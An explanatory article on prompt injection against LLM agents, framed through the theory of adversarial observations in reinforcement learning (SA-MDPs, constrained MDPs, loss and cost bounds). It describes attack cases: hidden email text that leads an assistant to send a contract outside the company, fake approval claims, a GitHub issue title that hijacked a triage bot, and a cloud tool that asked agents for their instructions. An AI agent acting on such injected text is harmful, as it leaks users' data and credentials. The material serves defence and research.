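# Prompt injection as an observation attack on language model agents that must follow rules

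## What happens when a language model agent reads hostile text?

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to carry out tasks by operating other software. It can search files, run code, browse the web, or read and send email for its user. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text that someone puts in this material to make the agent act for them instead of for the user. Security researchers have studied the problem since 2022, mostly by building attacks and defences and measuring how often each succeeds.

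Older work in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards, uses mathematics to study a similar problem, in which an adversary can falsify what an agent observes. Some of this work also requires the agent to keep the harm it causes below a limit. A robot acting on a doctored camera image is in a similar position to an email assistant acting on a doctored message. How similar depends on how language model agents take in text.

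### One cycle of an agent

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent first receives a system prompt, in which the developer sets out its role, and the user's request. Some agents then fetch background documents from a database, and some write out their reasoning. Next the model generates a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a search term or a recipient's address. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the agent's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The loop repeats until the task is complete or a stopping condition applies.

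Of these inputs, Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and tool output as untrusted, because the agent does not fully control the environment that produces tool output. All three still end up in the same context. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that before each step, a template flattens the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The template inserts special markers to show where a system message, a user message or a tool result begins. Beyond those markers, nothing in the model's architecture keeps the parts separate, and the same layers process a developer's rule and a stranger's email.

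Developers can train a model to give the marked parts different authority. Training only makes the model tend to respect these differences, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, calls such protection "probabilistic at best". A conventional mail program, by contrast, never treats the body of a message as code, so if a message contains the words "delete all files", the program displays them without deleting anything.

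Many useful tasks require an agent to follow instructions it finds in tool output, so forbidding this outright would block them. For example, a user who tells a coding agent to set up a project according to its installation guide wants the agent to follow the guide's instructions. The agent therefore has to judge which of the instructions it reads fall within what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, and found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook them.

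### Direct and indirect injection

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples using GPT-3, then a leading language model from OpenAI. Goodside asked the model to translate an English text into French, but the text contained an order to do something else, and the model followed it. The same thing happened with a longer prompt that included a warning about possible tricks in the text and insisted on the translation. Willison traced the weakness to how developers built software on GPT-3, joining a fixed instruction and the user's input into a single string.

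The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an attack on databases in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a form and poorly written code executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database treats the input only as data. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and others for data, but added in April 2023 that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

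In a direct injection, the attacker supplies the user's input. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and Twitter users soon got it to issue threats and repeat its own instructions. Direct injection resembles jailbreaking, in which someone, usually the user, tries to get a model to produce content that its safety training forbids. Hofer and colleagues distinguish the two by the attacker's goal. An injection exploits the way trusted and untrusted text are joined, and the action it aims for may look harmless in itself, such as sending an email, which the agent does routinely.

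Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the user is honest and the attacker never interacts directly with the application. Once an application retrieves web pages or messages, anyone who can write to those sources can place text where the model will read it. The researchers demonstrated this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they built with GPT-4. When a user had Bing Chat open beside a web page, text on that page could steer the model even if a human visitor could not see it. An attacker can leave such text on a page for a model to retrieve later, or send it by email.

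Greshake and colleagues named email assistants as a likely target because they can read an attacker's message, look up private data and send mail. They pointed out that the same abilities could let an injection copy itself from one mailbox to the next, like a computer worm. Research has since moved toward indirect injection. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 dealt with indirect injection and 17 with direct. In discussions of agents, "prompt injection" on its own generally means the indirect kind.

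### An email assistant with one rule

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant with tools for reading the inbox, opening documents, and sending mail. The system prompt contains a rule against sending documents to addresses outside the company without the user's approval. A user asks the assistant to go through the new mail and answer whatever needs an answer.

An inbox without hostile text might contain a colleague's request to move a meeting to Thursday, a supplier's question about whether an invoice has arrived, and a newsletter. The assistant reads the messages, checks the documents for the invoice, sends two short replies without attachments, and reports back to the user. If the supplier had asked for a copy of the signed contract, the assistant should have asked the user before sending it.

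The injected inbox holds the same three messages, but the supplier's message has extra text below the signature, in lettering that a person would overlook. This text addresses the assistant, looks like an official notice, and describes forwarding the contract to an outside address as a routine part of handling the mail. If the model treats the text as an instruction, its next tool call opens the contract and the one after that sends it away, with every tool working as designed.

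The passage could falsely state that the user approved the transfer yesterday, without containing any command. An assistant that carefully checked the rule would then conclude that its condition was met. A false command can lead the agent to act on it instead of the user's request, whereas a false report of approval leaves the request and the rule in place but misleads the agent about a fact on which the rule depends. In both cases the wrong person receives the contract, but a defence against one attack may not stop the other.

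*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers two conventions that make the rule precise. First, only an authorised user, an administrator or the developer may set the policy, and external content cannot widen the agent's permissions. A claim of approval inside an email therefore does not change what the agent may do, however convincing it looks. Second, a forbidden action is not a violation if another component blocks it before execution. If the model generates a call that would send the contract outside the company, the assistant breaks the rule only if the contract is sent.

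Attackers already write such messages. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails with hidden instructions. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that these emails aim to manipulate both AI assistants and the people those assistants work for.

### Injection outside the laboratory

In February 2026, an attacker used a compromised credential to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool of Cline, a widely used coding assistant. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account from the grith.ai blog of how the attacker got the credential. An AI bot was sorting the reports that people file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attacker wrote an instruction into the title of one report, and the bot carried it out. For eight hours after the unauthorised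 version was released, anyone who installed or updated the tool also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer. People downloaded the package about 4,000 times before it was taken down.

Cline said afterwards that the unauthorised version delivered no malicious code and that its code editor extensions were never affected. This is compatible with the account LWN relays, because OpenClaw is a product in its own right, not malware, though the developers who received it had not agreed to install it. The attack is instructive for the email assistant because the attacker needed only a one-line report title, and anyone could file a report.

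*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a case from December 2026 in which the hostile text came from the service the agent was using. A developer had an AI agent query Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud computing provider, through the company's official command-line tool. Some calls returned a long block of English text instead of the normal answer. The text contained a request for the user's login name and public IP address, the agent's name and model, its current task, and the instructions it was operating under. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent these prompts to counter suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop. There is no sign that any agent complied, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

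The developer had checked the connection and found a valid certificate for the provider's own domain. Such a certificate shows where text came from, but the usual network security tools do not determine whether an agent should follow instructions in that text.

### The assistant as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning researchers model situations like the assistant's as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states *s*, a set of actions *a*, a reward *r(s, a)* for taking action *a* in state *s*, and the probability *P(s′ | s, a)* that this action leads to state *s′*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the email assistant, the state would include the mailbox, the documents, the user's request and a record of what the user has approved. An action is a tool call or a final reply, and the reward could be 1 when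 the assistant completes the user's task and 0 otherwise.

A policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability *π(a | s)* of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value, r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a task that the assistant completes at its third step is worth 0.9² = 0.81, and one it completes at its tenth is worth about 0.39, so the assistant must finish the task soon to get a high value.

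The rule about documents enters as a second quantity. Let the cost *c(s, a)* be 1 whenever a document goes to an outside address without approval, and 0 at all other times. A constrained MDP asks for the policy with the highest value among those that satisfy

Cost(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ κ

where κ is the largest expected cost that the designer will accept. Setting κ = 0 forbids any chance of a leak. If a run can contain at most one leak, and one leaves out the discounting for simplicity, the expected cost is just the probability of a leak, and κ = 0.01 tolerates one in a hundred runs.

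The expected number of leaks depends on which inboxes the assistant reads. If one inbox in 200 contains an injection, and the assistant leaks one document whenever it reads an injection and none otherwise, the expected number of leaks per inbox is 0.005, which is below a limit of 0.01. But if an attacker sends an injection to a particular user, the expected number for that user's inbox rises to 1. A limit that holds on average therefore doesn't protect a user who is targeted, and a useful guarantee would have to hold for the worst text an attacker could send.

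A language model assistant also differs from a policy in an MDP because it responds to the text in its context rather than to the true state. Hofer and colleagues divide that text into a fixed part, which contains the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions, and a part that the attacker controls. The attacker searches for the wording that makes a chosen output most probable. The model's behaviour can change completely during the search, even though the user's wishes stay the same and no one has given approval.

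Prompt injection closely resembles the state-adversarial MDP, a model from robust reinforcement learning in which an adversary chooses what the agent observes but does not change the true state. The match is not exact, because an injected email really is in the mailbox and so is part of the state as well as the observation. But the assistant does have a task, a rule and an input channel that an attacker can write to. Does the theory of attacked observations apply to it, and do any of the theory's guarantees still hold?

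## What has been proved about agents whose observations are attacked?

Researchers have known since 2017 that reinforcement learning agents can fail when someone tampers with what they observe. Many early attacks altered the screens of Atari video games with noise too faint for a person to notice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced a mathematical model of such attacks, the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. In an SA-MDP, an adversary chooses what the agent sees.

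### How the model works

At each step the environment is in a true state *s*, which the adversary knows. The adversary picks an observation *ν(s)* from the perturbation set *B(s)*, the set of observations it may show the agent in that state. The agent sees only *ν(s)* and draws its action from *π(a | ν(s))*. The reward and the next state depend on this action and on the true state *s*. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car with a faulty GPS reading. The car plans a route that would be safe from the position it reads, but it is somewhere else and hits a wall.

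Every observation in the model is itself a state, so the adversary deceives the agent by making one state look like another. The theory assumes that the adversary looks only at the current state, follows the same rule throughout, and tries to minimize the agent's total reward.

The perturbation set *B(s)* limits which observations the adversary can show the agent in state *s*. If the adversary could show any state at any time, it could show the same one forever, and the agent would lose nothing by ignoring its observations. In experiments with simulated robots, *B(s)* usually contains every observation in which each measurement is within a fixed amount of its true value. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, object that an error of the same size can be harmless in one measurement and very harmful in another. They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earned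 a total reward of about 3,548 without interference. Adding 0.4 to the measured angle of its torso made no noticeable difference, but adding 0.4 to the torso's measured rotation speed cut the reward to 415. They propose computing a separate limit for each measurement in each state, based on how much loss of reward the evaluator will accept. The theorems below hold for any choice of *B(s)*, but they don't determine which set to use, and a guarantee for one set doesn't cover attacks outside it.

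### Robust and partially observable MDPs

Two older models of uncertainty are easy to confuse with the SA-MDP. In a robust MDP, the agent always sees the true state but does not know exactly how the environment will respond to its actions. The designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them. This suits a robot whose weight or friction may differ from the values in the simulator.

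*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains when such problems are easy to solve. The usual condition is rectangularity, meaning that the worst transition probabilities in one state do not restrict those in another. Under this condition, extensions of the standard algorithms efficiently find a uniformly optimal policy, one that is best from every starting state. Ordinary MDPs always have such a policy too, but SA-MDPs may not.

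In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent's observations depend on the true state through fixed probabilities, as with a sensor whose error rate is known. An agent that knows these probabilities can use its observations so far to work out which states are likely. An adversary has no fixed error rate, because it chooses observations to exploit the particular policy it faces.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that an agent facing an adversary with a fixed rule has a POMDP to solve, while an adversary attacking an agent with a fixed policy has an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve.

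### Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy

Suppose a designer has a finished policy *π* and wants to know how badly an adversary could make it perform. Let *V(s)* be a guess at the total reward the policy earns from state *s* under the worst attack. Zhang and colleagues improve the guess with the following update, which they apply to every state:

new V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

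For each observation *ŝ* that the adversary may show, the update computes which actions the agent would take and the immediate and future reward those actions would earn in the true state. It then keeps the lowest result.

They proved that this update is a contraction. Each round multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most the discount factor γ, so repeated updates converge to a single answer, the policy's exact value under the worst attack. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a starting guess between 0 and 100 is wrong by at most 100, and 459 rounds are enough to bring the error below 1. The calculation requires a list of all states and full knowledge of how the environment behaves.

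When the environment is too large for this, an attacker can train an adversary with reinforcement learning instead. The adversary's actions are the observations it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained such adversaries against simulated robots. They needed no access to the agent's internal workings, because the adversary treated the agent as part of its environment. A standard agent controlling Ant, a four-legged robot, had an average reward of 5,687 without interference, 268 under the strongest earlier attack, and −872 under the learned attack, which made it walk in the wrong direction. Testing with only the earlier attack would have made the agent seem considerably safer than it was.

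### A three-state example

Finding a good policy is harder than evaluating one, and Zhang and colleagues show why with a small example. The environment has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". Moving on takes the agent from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃, and from S₃ back to S₁. The agent earns 1 for moving on from S₁ and 1 for staying in S₂ or S₃. Every other choice earns 0. The discount factor is 0.99, so an agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

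Without an adversary, the agent can earn 100 from any starting state by moving on whenever it sees S₁ and staying whenever it sees S₂ or S₃.

Now suppose the adversary can show the agent any of the three states at any time. When the agent is in S₁, the adversary shows S₂, so the agent stays and earns nothing. When the agent is in S₂ or S₃, the adversary shows S₁, so the agent moves on and earns nothing. The best ordinary policy then has a value of 0 from every state.

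An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a fair coin at each step has an even chance of choosing the rewarded action in any state, so its value is 50 from every state, with or without an adversary. The table gives the value of several policies under the worst attack. The last row is a further calculation for an agent that also ignores its observations but usually stays.

| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
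|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move on with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

In an ordinary MDP, a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, can do at least as well as any random one. The example shows that this fails in SA-MDPs. Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, and the adversary can reduce the value of each to 0 by always prompting the wrong action. The other two are "always stay" and "always move on", and neither matches the fair coin from all three states.

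The example also has no optimal policy among those that look only at the current observation, even if they may act at random. An optimal policy would have to earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, since "always stay" does. The adversary can show any of the three states while the agent is in S₂, so the policy would always have to stay, whichever state it saw. But then it would earn nothing from S₁, where flipping the coin earns 50.

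In an ordinary MDP, the designer can choose the best action for each state separately. But in an SA-MDP, the adversary can show the agent the same observation in several true states, so improving the agent's response for one state can make it worse for another. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual definition of an optimal policy is probably unsuitable for SA-MDPs.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) shows that the difficulty disappears if the true state and every observation the adversary may show in its place have the same best action. The ordinary optimal policy is then also the best policy under attack. This assumption is plausible for faint noise on a game screen, which rarely changes what a player should do. It fails in the three-state example, where the adversary can make a state in which the agent should stay look like one in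 which it should move on.

### A bound on the loss

Even without an optimal policy, a designer can limit the damage by making the agent respond in nearly the same way to all the observations that the adversary could show. Zhang and colleagues measure the difference between two responses by the total variation distance, written D_TV. This is the largest difference in the probability that two action distributions give to any set of actions. It is 0 if the agent behaves identically in both cases and 1 if it never takes the same action in both. Their theorem limits how much value a policy can lose under the worst attack:

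largest loss over all states ≤ α × the largest D_TV( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

where the maximum on the right covers every state *s* and every *ŝ* in *B(s)*, and

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] × max |r|

Here max |r| is the largest absolute reward that the agent can receive in one step.

This constant is slightly too small. The proof uses an earlier inequality from constrained policy optimisation but omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. Restoring it gives α = 2 max |r| / (1 − γ)². For example, suppose γ = 0.5 and an agent earns 1 per step for a safe action, but after one wrong action it receives −1 at that step and every later step. If an attack raises the probability of the wrong action from 0 to 0.01, the agent loses about 0.079. The published formula bounds the loss at 0.06, which is too low, while the corrected one bounds it at 0.08. For γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the correction only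 changes α from 19,802 to 20,000.

The constant is large because errors can have lasting effects. With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect plans about 100 steps ahead. An attack can cause an error at each of these steps, and a single error can leave the agent earning little for the next 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 in total, so the bound is informative only when the total variation distance is below 0.005, which means an attack can shift the agent's probability of any set of actions by at most half a percentage point. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 5 percentage points.

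In the three-state example, the coin-tossing agent acts identically on every observation, so the distance is 0 and it loses nothing under attack, although its reward is not very high even without one. The best ordinary policy responds to S₁ and S₂ with opposite actions, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows a loss of about 20,000, although the actual loss is 100. A small distance guarantees that an attack changes little, but it does not guarantee a high reward. The theorem also sets no separate limit on how often the agent breaks a rule. It has mainly been used in training, where Zhang and colleagues penalise policies that respond differently to similar observations.

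### Four places to attack

Observations are only one part of an agent's exchange with its environment. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four "attack surfaces", in the order in which they come up during a step:

- A state attack changes the true state of the environment.
- An observation attack changes what the agent sees. If the agent would otherwise see the full state, this is the attack that the SA-MDP describes.
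- An action attack replaces the agent's action before the environment receives it.
- A reward attack changes the reward that the agent receives.

An attacker makes a state attack on an email assistant by deleting a message from the mailbox, and an action attack by changing the recipient's address after the assistant has issued a correct command. As in the SA-MDP, the attacker may only make changes from a permitted set, which can represent what is physically possible or what would go unnoticed.

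McMahan and colleagues proved that the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP for any combination of these surfaces, as long as the agent's policy is fixed. They split each step into four smaller ones, one for each opportunity to interfere. The attacker's state is a record of what has happened so far in the current step, and its action is the change it makes. The attacker can forget the record when the next step begins. Its reward can be the agent's loss, or it can be 1 each time the agent takes an action the attacker wants.

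The resulting MDP is polynomially larger than the original problem. If the rewards take finitely many values, or the attacker cannot change them, standard algorithms find the best attack in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker who does not know the environment or the policy can learn the best attack from a polynomial number of interactions. But the problem's size includes the number of possible states, which is enormous for an agent that reads images or text.

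McMahan and colleagues argue that a defender should not prepare for just one known attack, because another attacker may use a different one, and an attacker might lie about its method to lure the defender into a bad policy. They therefore model defence as a game in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses the best response to it. Once the attacker can change observations, finding a good defence is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a very large class of difficult problems, including many in scheduling and logistics. The result holds even if the defender accepts a policy within a chosen margin of the best one, and even if neither side may use memory.

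The proof starts with any POMDP in which each state produces one definite observation, and defines *B(s)* to contain only that observation. The adversary then has no choice to make, so the best defence is the best policy for the POMDP. Finding that policy was already known to be NP-hard, so finding the best defence is at least as hard. The difficulty comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about the true state, not from the adversary. The result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular system may still be easy to defend.

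If the agent can see the full state and the attacker cannot change what it sees, the best defence against a purely hostile attacker can be found in polynomial time, even when the attacker can change states and actions. The agent knows the current state each time it acts, so it can plan backwards from the end, assuming the worst reply to each of its moves.

McMahan and colleagues demonstrated the attacks on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent had 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one, earning 1 for each step on which it entered or remained at the goal and losing 20 each time it entered a lava cell. Without interference, it earned 3. The attacker could interfere only in two regions at the edges, one of which lay on the agent's route. The best observation attack tricked the agent into walking into lava and reduced its total to −100. The best action attack reduced it to −160, and the best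 state attack to 0. The researchers then computed a defence for an agent that knew where interference was possible. This agent still earned 3, because the grid happened to have a route between the two regions that was no longer than the original one.

### What memory changes

The policies discussed so far respond only to the current observation. An agent that remembers earlier observations might notice inconsistencies, such as appearing to jump across a room in one step. Zhang and colleagues (2021) give an example on a grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary could make the agent believe it was in a neighbouring cell. The ordinary optimal policy repeatedly walked into a trap. The researchers then held the adversary's rule fixed and used a POMDP solver to find a policy with memory, which almost eliminated the effect of the attack with only eight internal memory states.

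A real adversary would respond to the new policy. When the same researchers gave simulated robots a neural network with memory but no training against attacks, the robots remained easy to defeat. Training them against an adversary that kept learning gave better results. On the Ant robot, agents trained this way earned a reward of 716 with memory and 33 without it, each under the strongest attack tried.

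In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when both the agent and the attacker have memory. They first proved that memory does not restore the optimal policy missing from the three-state example.

The argument starts with an agent in S₁ and an adversary that always shows the truth. To earn anything, the agent must eventually move on, after seeing S₁ a certain number of times and staying each time before that. Now suppose the agent starts in S₃ and the adversary shows it S₁ just as many times. The agent has the same memories as before, so it again moves on with some probability, but here moving on loses reward. It therefore earns less than 100 from S₃, where an agent that always stays earns exactly 100. So no policy can be best from both starting states, however much it remembers. The proof assumes that the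 agent cannot see its rewards as it acts. Otherwise, it could infer from earning 1 for staying that it was not in S₁.

If the agent knows where it starts, it can defeat every attack by ignoring what it sees. From S₁, it can move on once and then stay forever, which earns 100. From S₂ or S₃, it can stay from the beginning. Each policy works only from the right starting state.

More generally, Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that for any given starting state or probability distribution over starting states, a best policy with memory exists and forms part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own. They also gave a method for finding an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side could gain more than a small amount *ε* by switching. The method splits each step into two, so that the adversary chooses an observation and the agent then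 chooses an action. This turns the problem into a type of game for which a solver already existed. The solver narrows the gap between an upper and a lower estimate of the value until it is smaller than *ε*.

The agent can do worse when both sides have memory than when neither does. In one small game, the agent's first action determined which states could come next, and the adversary could then misreport the state. An adversary with memory could adapt its misleading reports to the agent's first action, instead of using the same ones whatever the agent had done. The game's value to the agent was 0.25 when neither side had memory and 0 when both did.

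The opposite happened in a version of the Atari game Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. In the standard game, the agent could plan its moves without looking at the screen, so an attack on its observations had no effect. The researchers therefore made it uncertain which of two similar positions the game started from. The agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, so giving both sides memory restored more than half of the value lost to the attack.

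The largest problem they solved was a randomly generated game with 10 steps and four possible actions at each step. It had 3.1 million states and 1.4 million information sets, which are groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart. The calculation took 2,200 seconds on one core of a laptop processor and used up to 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Games with 8 steps took 52 seconds on average, and games with 6 steps took 1.5 seconds. At that rate of growth, exact solutions are practical only for problems that have few steps or few situations that the agent must tell apart. Freeway had few such situations, and the solver handled 12 decisions in about two seconds.

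## What changes when the attacked agent must keep to a constraint?

The results so far measure an attack by the reward the agent loses. But an email assistant earns its full reward if it answers every message, even if it also sends the contract to a stranger. An agent that must follow a rule also has to keep its expected cost within a limit κ.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied how an observation attack can affect this cost. Their agent works in a constrained MDP and faces the adversary of the SA-MDP. The adversary in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) instead acts on the environment itself. Liu and colleagues found that attacks designed to reduce an agent's reward often fail to make it unsafe, while an attack designed to increase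 its reward can be very dangerous.

### Tempting policies

Liu and colleagues call a policy feasible if its expected cost is at most κ. The optimal policy is the feasible policy that earns the most reward. A policy is tempting if it earns more reward than the optimal policy, and a problem is tempting if it has a tempting policy.

A tempting policy earns more reward than the best feasible policy, so it must break the constraint. If a problem has no tempting policies, the constraint doesn't lower the highest reward the agent can earn, because a policy that keeps to the constraint can achieve it. Liu and colleagues therefore consider only tempting problems, which have at least one tempting policy.

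Suppose the email assistant is allowed to leak a document in at most one run in a hundred, so κ = 0.01. A cautious policy always asks the user before it sends a document outside the company. Some users don't reply in time, so the policy completes 80% of its tasks, but it never leaks anything. A hasty policy sends documents without asking. It completes 95% of its tasks and makes an unapproved transfer in 20% of runs. If the designer can choose only between these two, the cautious policy is optimal and the hasty one is tempting.

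The cautious policy incurs no cost, so a designer who may combine the two policies can get more tasks completed within the limit. At the start of each run, the assistant could choose the hasty policy with probability 0.05 and the cautious one otherwise. Its expected cost would then be 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, exactly the limit, and it would complete 80.75% of its tasks.

Liu and colleagues use the same construction to prove that the optimal policy of any tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly κ. Suppose that an optimal policy π\* costs less than κ, and let π′ be a tempting policy, which must cost more. Choose between them at the start of each run, taking π′ with probability

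α = [κ − Cost(π\*)] / [Cost(π′) − Cost(π\*)]

The mixture's cost is exactly κ, so it is feasible. It also gets more reward than π\* because π′ does, so π\* is not optimal.

The proof needs a larger class of policies than usual, because the agent picks a policy at random at the start and must remember its choice throughout the run. Liu and colleagues add a fixed indicator to the policy to record this choice, and say that most environments don't require it. In a standard constrained MDP, a policy that randomises separately in each state can match the average reward and cost of any such mixture of policies. The extra memory matters when the designer restricts the policies further, for instance to deterministic ones.

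An optimal policy whose expected cost is at the limit has no margin, so any attack that raises that cost breaks the constraint. If κ = 0, this is true of every feasible policy. But trained agents often have a margin. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that standard gradient-based training often settles on policies that cost less than the limit, and proposes a method that moves them closer to the limit to gain reward. The policies that Liu and colleagues attacked had a cost limit of 5 per episode, and one of them averaged 0.16 when it wasn't attacked. The lemma therefore doesn't fully explain why those policies failed, since an attack had to raise that policy's average cost from 0.16 to above 5 to break the constraint.

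### Raising the reward to cause violations

Liu and colleagues judge an attack *ν* on a policy *π* by two quantities:

effectiveness = Cost(π under ν) − Cost(π)

stealth = V(π under ν) − V(π)

An attack is effective if it raises the expected cost, even if the cost stays below κ. It is stealthy if the agent's reward does not fall. Operators can usually monitor progress on a task, such as a vehicle's speed or its distance from the goal, but they may not notice a safety problem until the vehicle hits something. A sharp drop in reward could therefore be the first sign of an attack.

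This definition places no limit on increases in reward, because operators usually set a minimum for acceptable performance and rarely a maximum. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also count an attack as stealthy if the reward falls by no more than a tolerated amount. Neither definition covers whether the falsified observation would look suspicious to someone inspecting it.

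The maximum-cost attacker chooses the observations in *B(s)* that maximize the agent's expected cost. The maximum-reward attacker chooses those that maximize the agent's expected reward, which is also what the agent's designer wants. This second attacker can still cause the agent to violate the constraint.

An attacked agent still follows a policy, because in each true state it sees a particular false observation and responds to it. Its actions therefore depend on the true state, although not in the way its designer intended. Suppose the agent was following the best feasible policy and the attack increases its reward. Its behaviour under attack then gets more reward than any feasible policy, which makes it a tempting policy. Every tempting policy breaks the constraint, so the cost must be above κ, even though an operator who watches only the reward sees an improvement.

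In the email example, an attacker could make it appear to the assistant that the user has approved every transfer. The assistant would then stop waiting for replies and, like the hasty policy, complete 95% of its tasks instead of about 80%, so its user would notice faster service before noticing any leak.

The argument requires that the perturbation set be large enough for the attacker to raise the reward, and that the reward rise above that of the best feasible policy. If a badly trained assistant completes 60% of its tasks and an attack raises this to 70%, the assistant may still be within its limit, because a feasible policy might also complete 70%.

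An attack that lowers an agent's reward can also make the agent safer. Liu and colleagues tested a reward-minimising attack on a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast and incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. The attack reduced the car's reward from 561 to 497 and its cost from 0.16 to 0. In the other three tasks they tried, the cost also stayed below the cost limit of 5. Someone who tested these agents only with such attacks would have judged them safe.

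When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, just as it does when minimising reward, so there is a best attack of each kind that doesn't choose observations at random. For small problems, the update from the previous section finds the maximum-cost attack, with costs in place of rewards and a maximum in place of the minimum.

For larger problems, Liu and colleagues approximate both attacks with critics, neural networks that estimate the future reward or cost of an action. A search starts from the true observation and changes it in small steps, staying within *B(s)*, to lead the agent to an action that the critic scores highly. The critic's estimate assumes that the agent will act normally from the next step on, even though the attack will continue. The search may also miss the worst observation. The practical attacks are therefore weaker than the exact maximum, which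 matters for the guarantee that Liu and colleagues offer.

### How far an attack can raise the cost

Liu and colleagues first bound the harm from a single false observation. They assume that *B(s)* contains every observation within a distance ε of the true state, and that the policy responds smoothly. If two observations are a distance *d* apart, the total variation distance between the agent's responses to them is at most *Ld*, where *L* is a constant. Suppose the adversary interferes once, in state *s*, and the agent sees the truth afterwards. Then

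increase in expected cost ≤ 2Lε [ p C + γC/(1 − γ) ]

Here *C* is the largest cost the agent can incur in one step, and *p* is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state directly from *s*. The factor 2*Lε* bounds how much probability the attack can move from one set of actions to another. The bracket bounds the cost any action can lead to, because the agent incurs at most *C* immediately, with probability at most *p*, and at most *C* at every later step.

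If the adversary can interfere at every step, the bound for a feasible policy becomes

Cost under attack ≤ κ + 2LεC [ 1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)² ] [ p_max + γ/(1 − γ) ]

where *p_max* is the largest value of *p* in any state. The last bracket, multiplied by 2*LεC*, is the one-step bound for the worst state. The term 1/(1 − γ) adds up the effect of interference at every step. The remaining term is needed because an attacked agent also ends up in states that it would not normally visit. The proof would support a 2 in place of the 4, so the published bound is correct but larger than it has to be.

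This bound on cost parallels Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost reward, and both use the same inequality from constrained policy optimisation. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly omitted a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which Liu and colleagues kept. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrected the omission.

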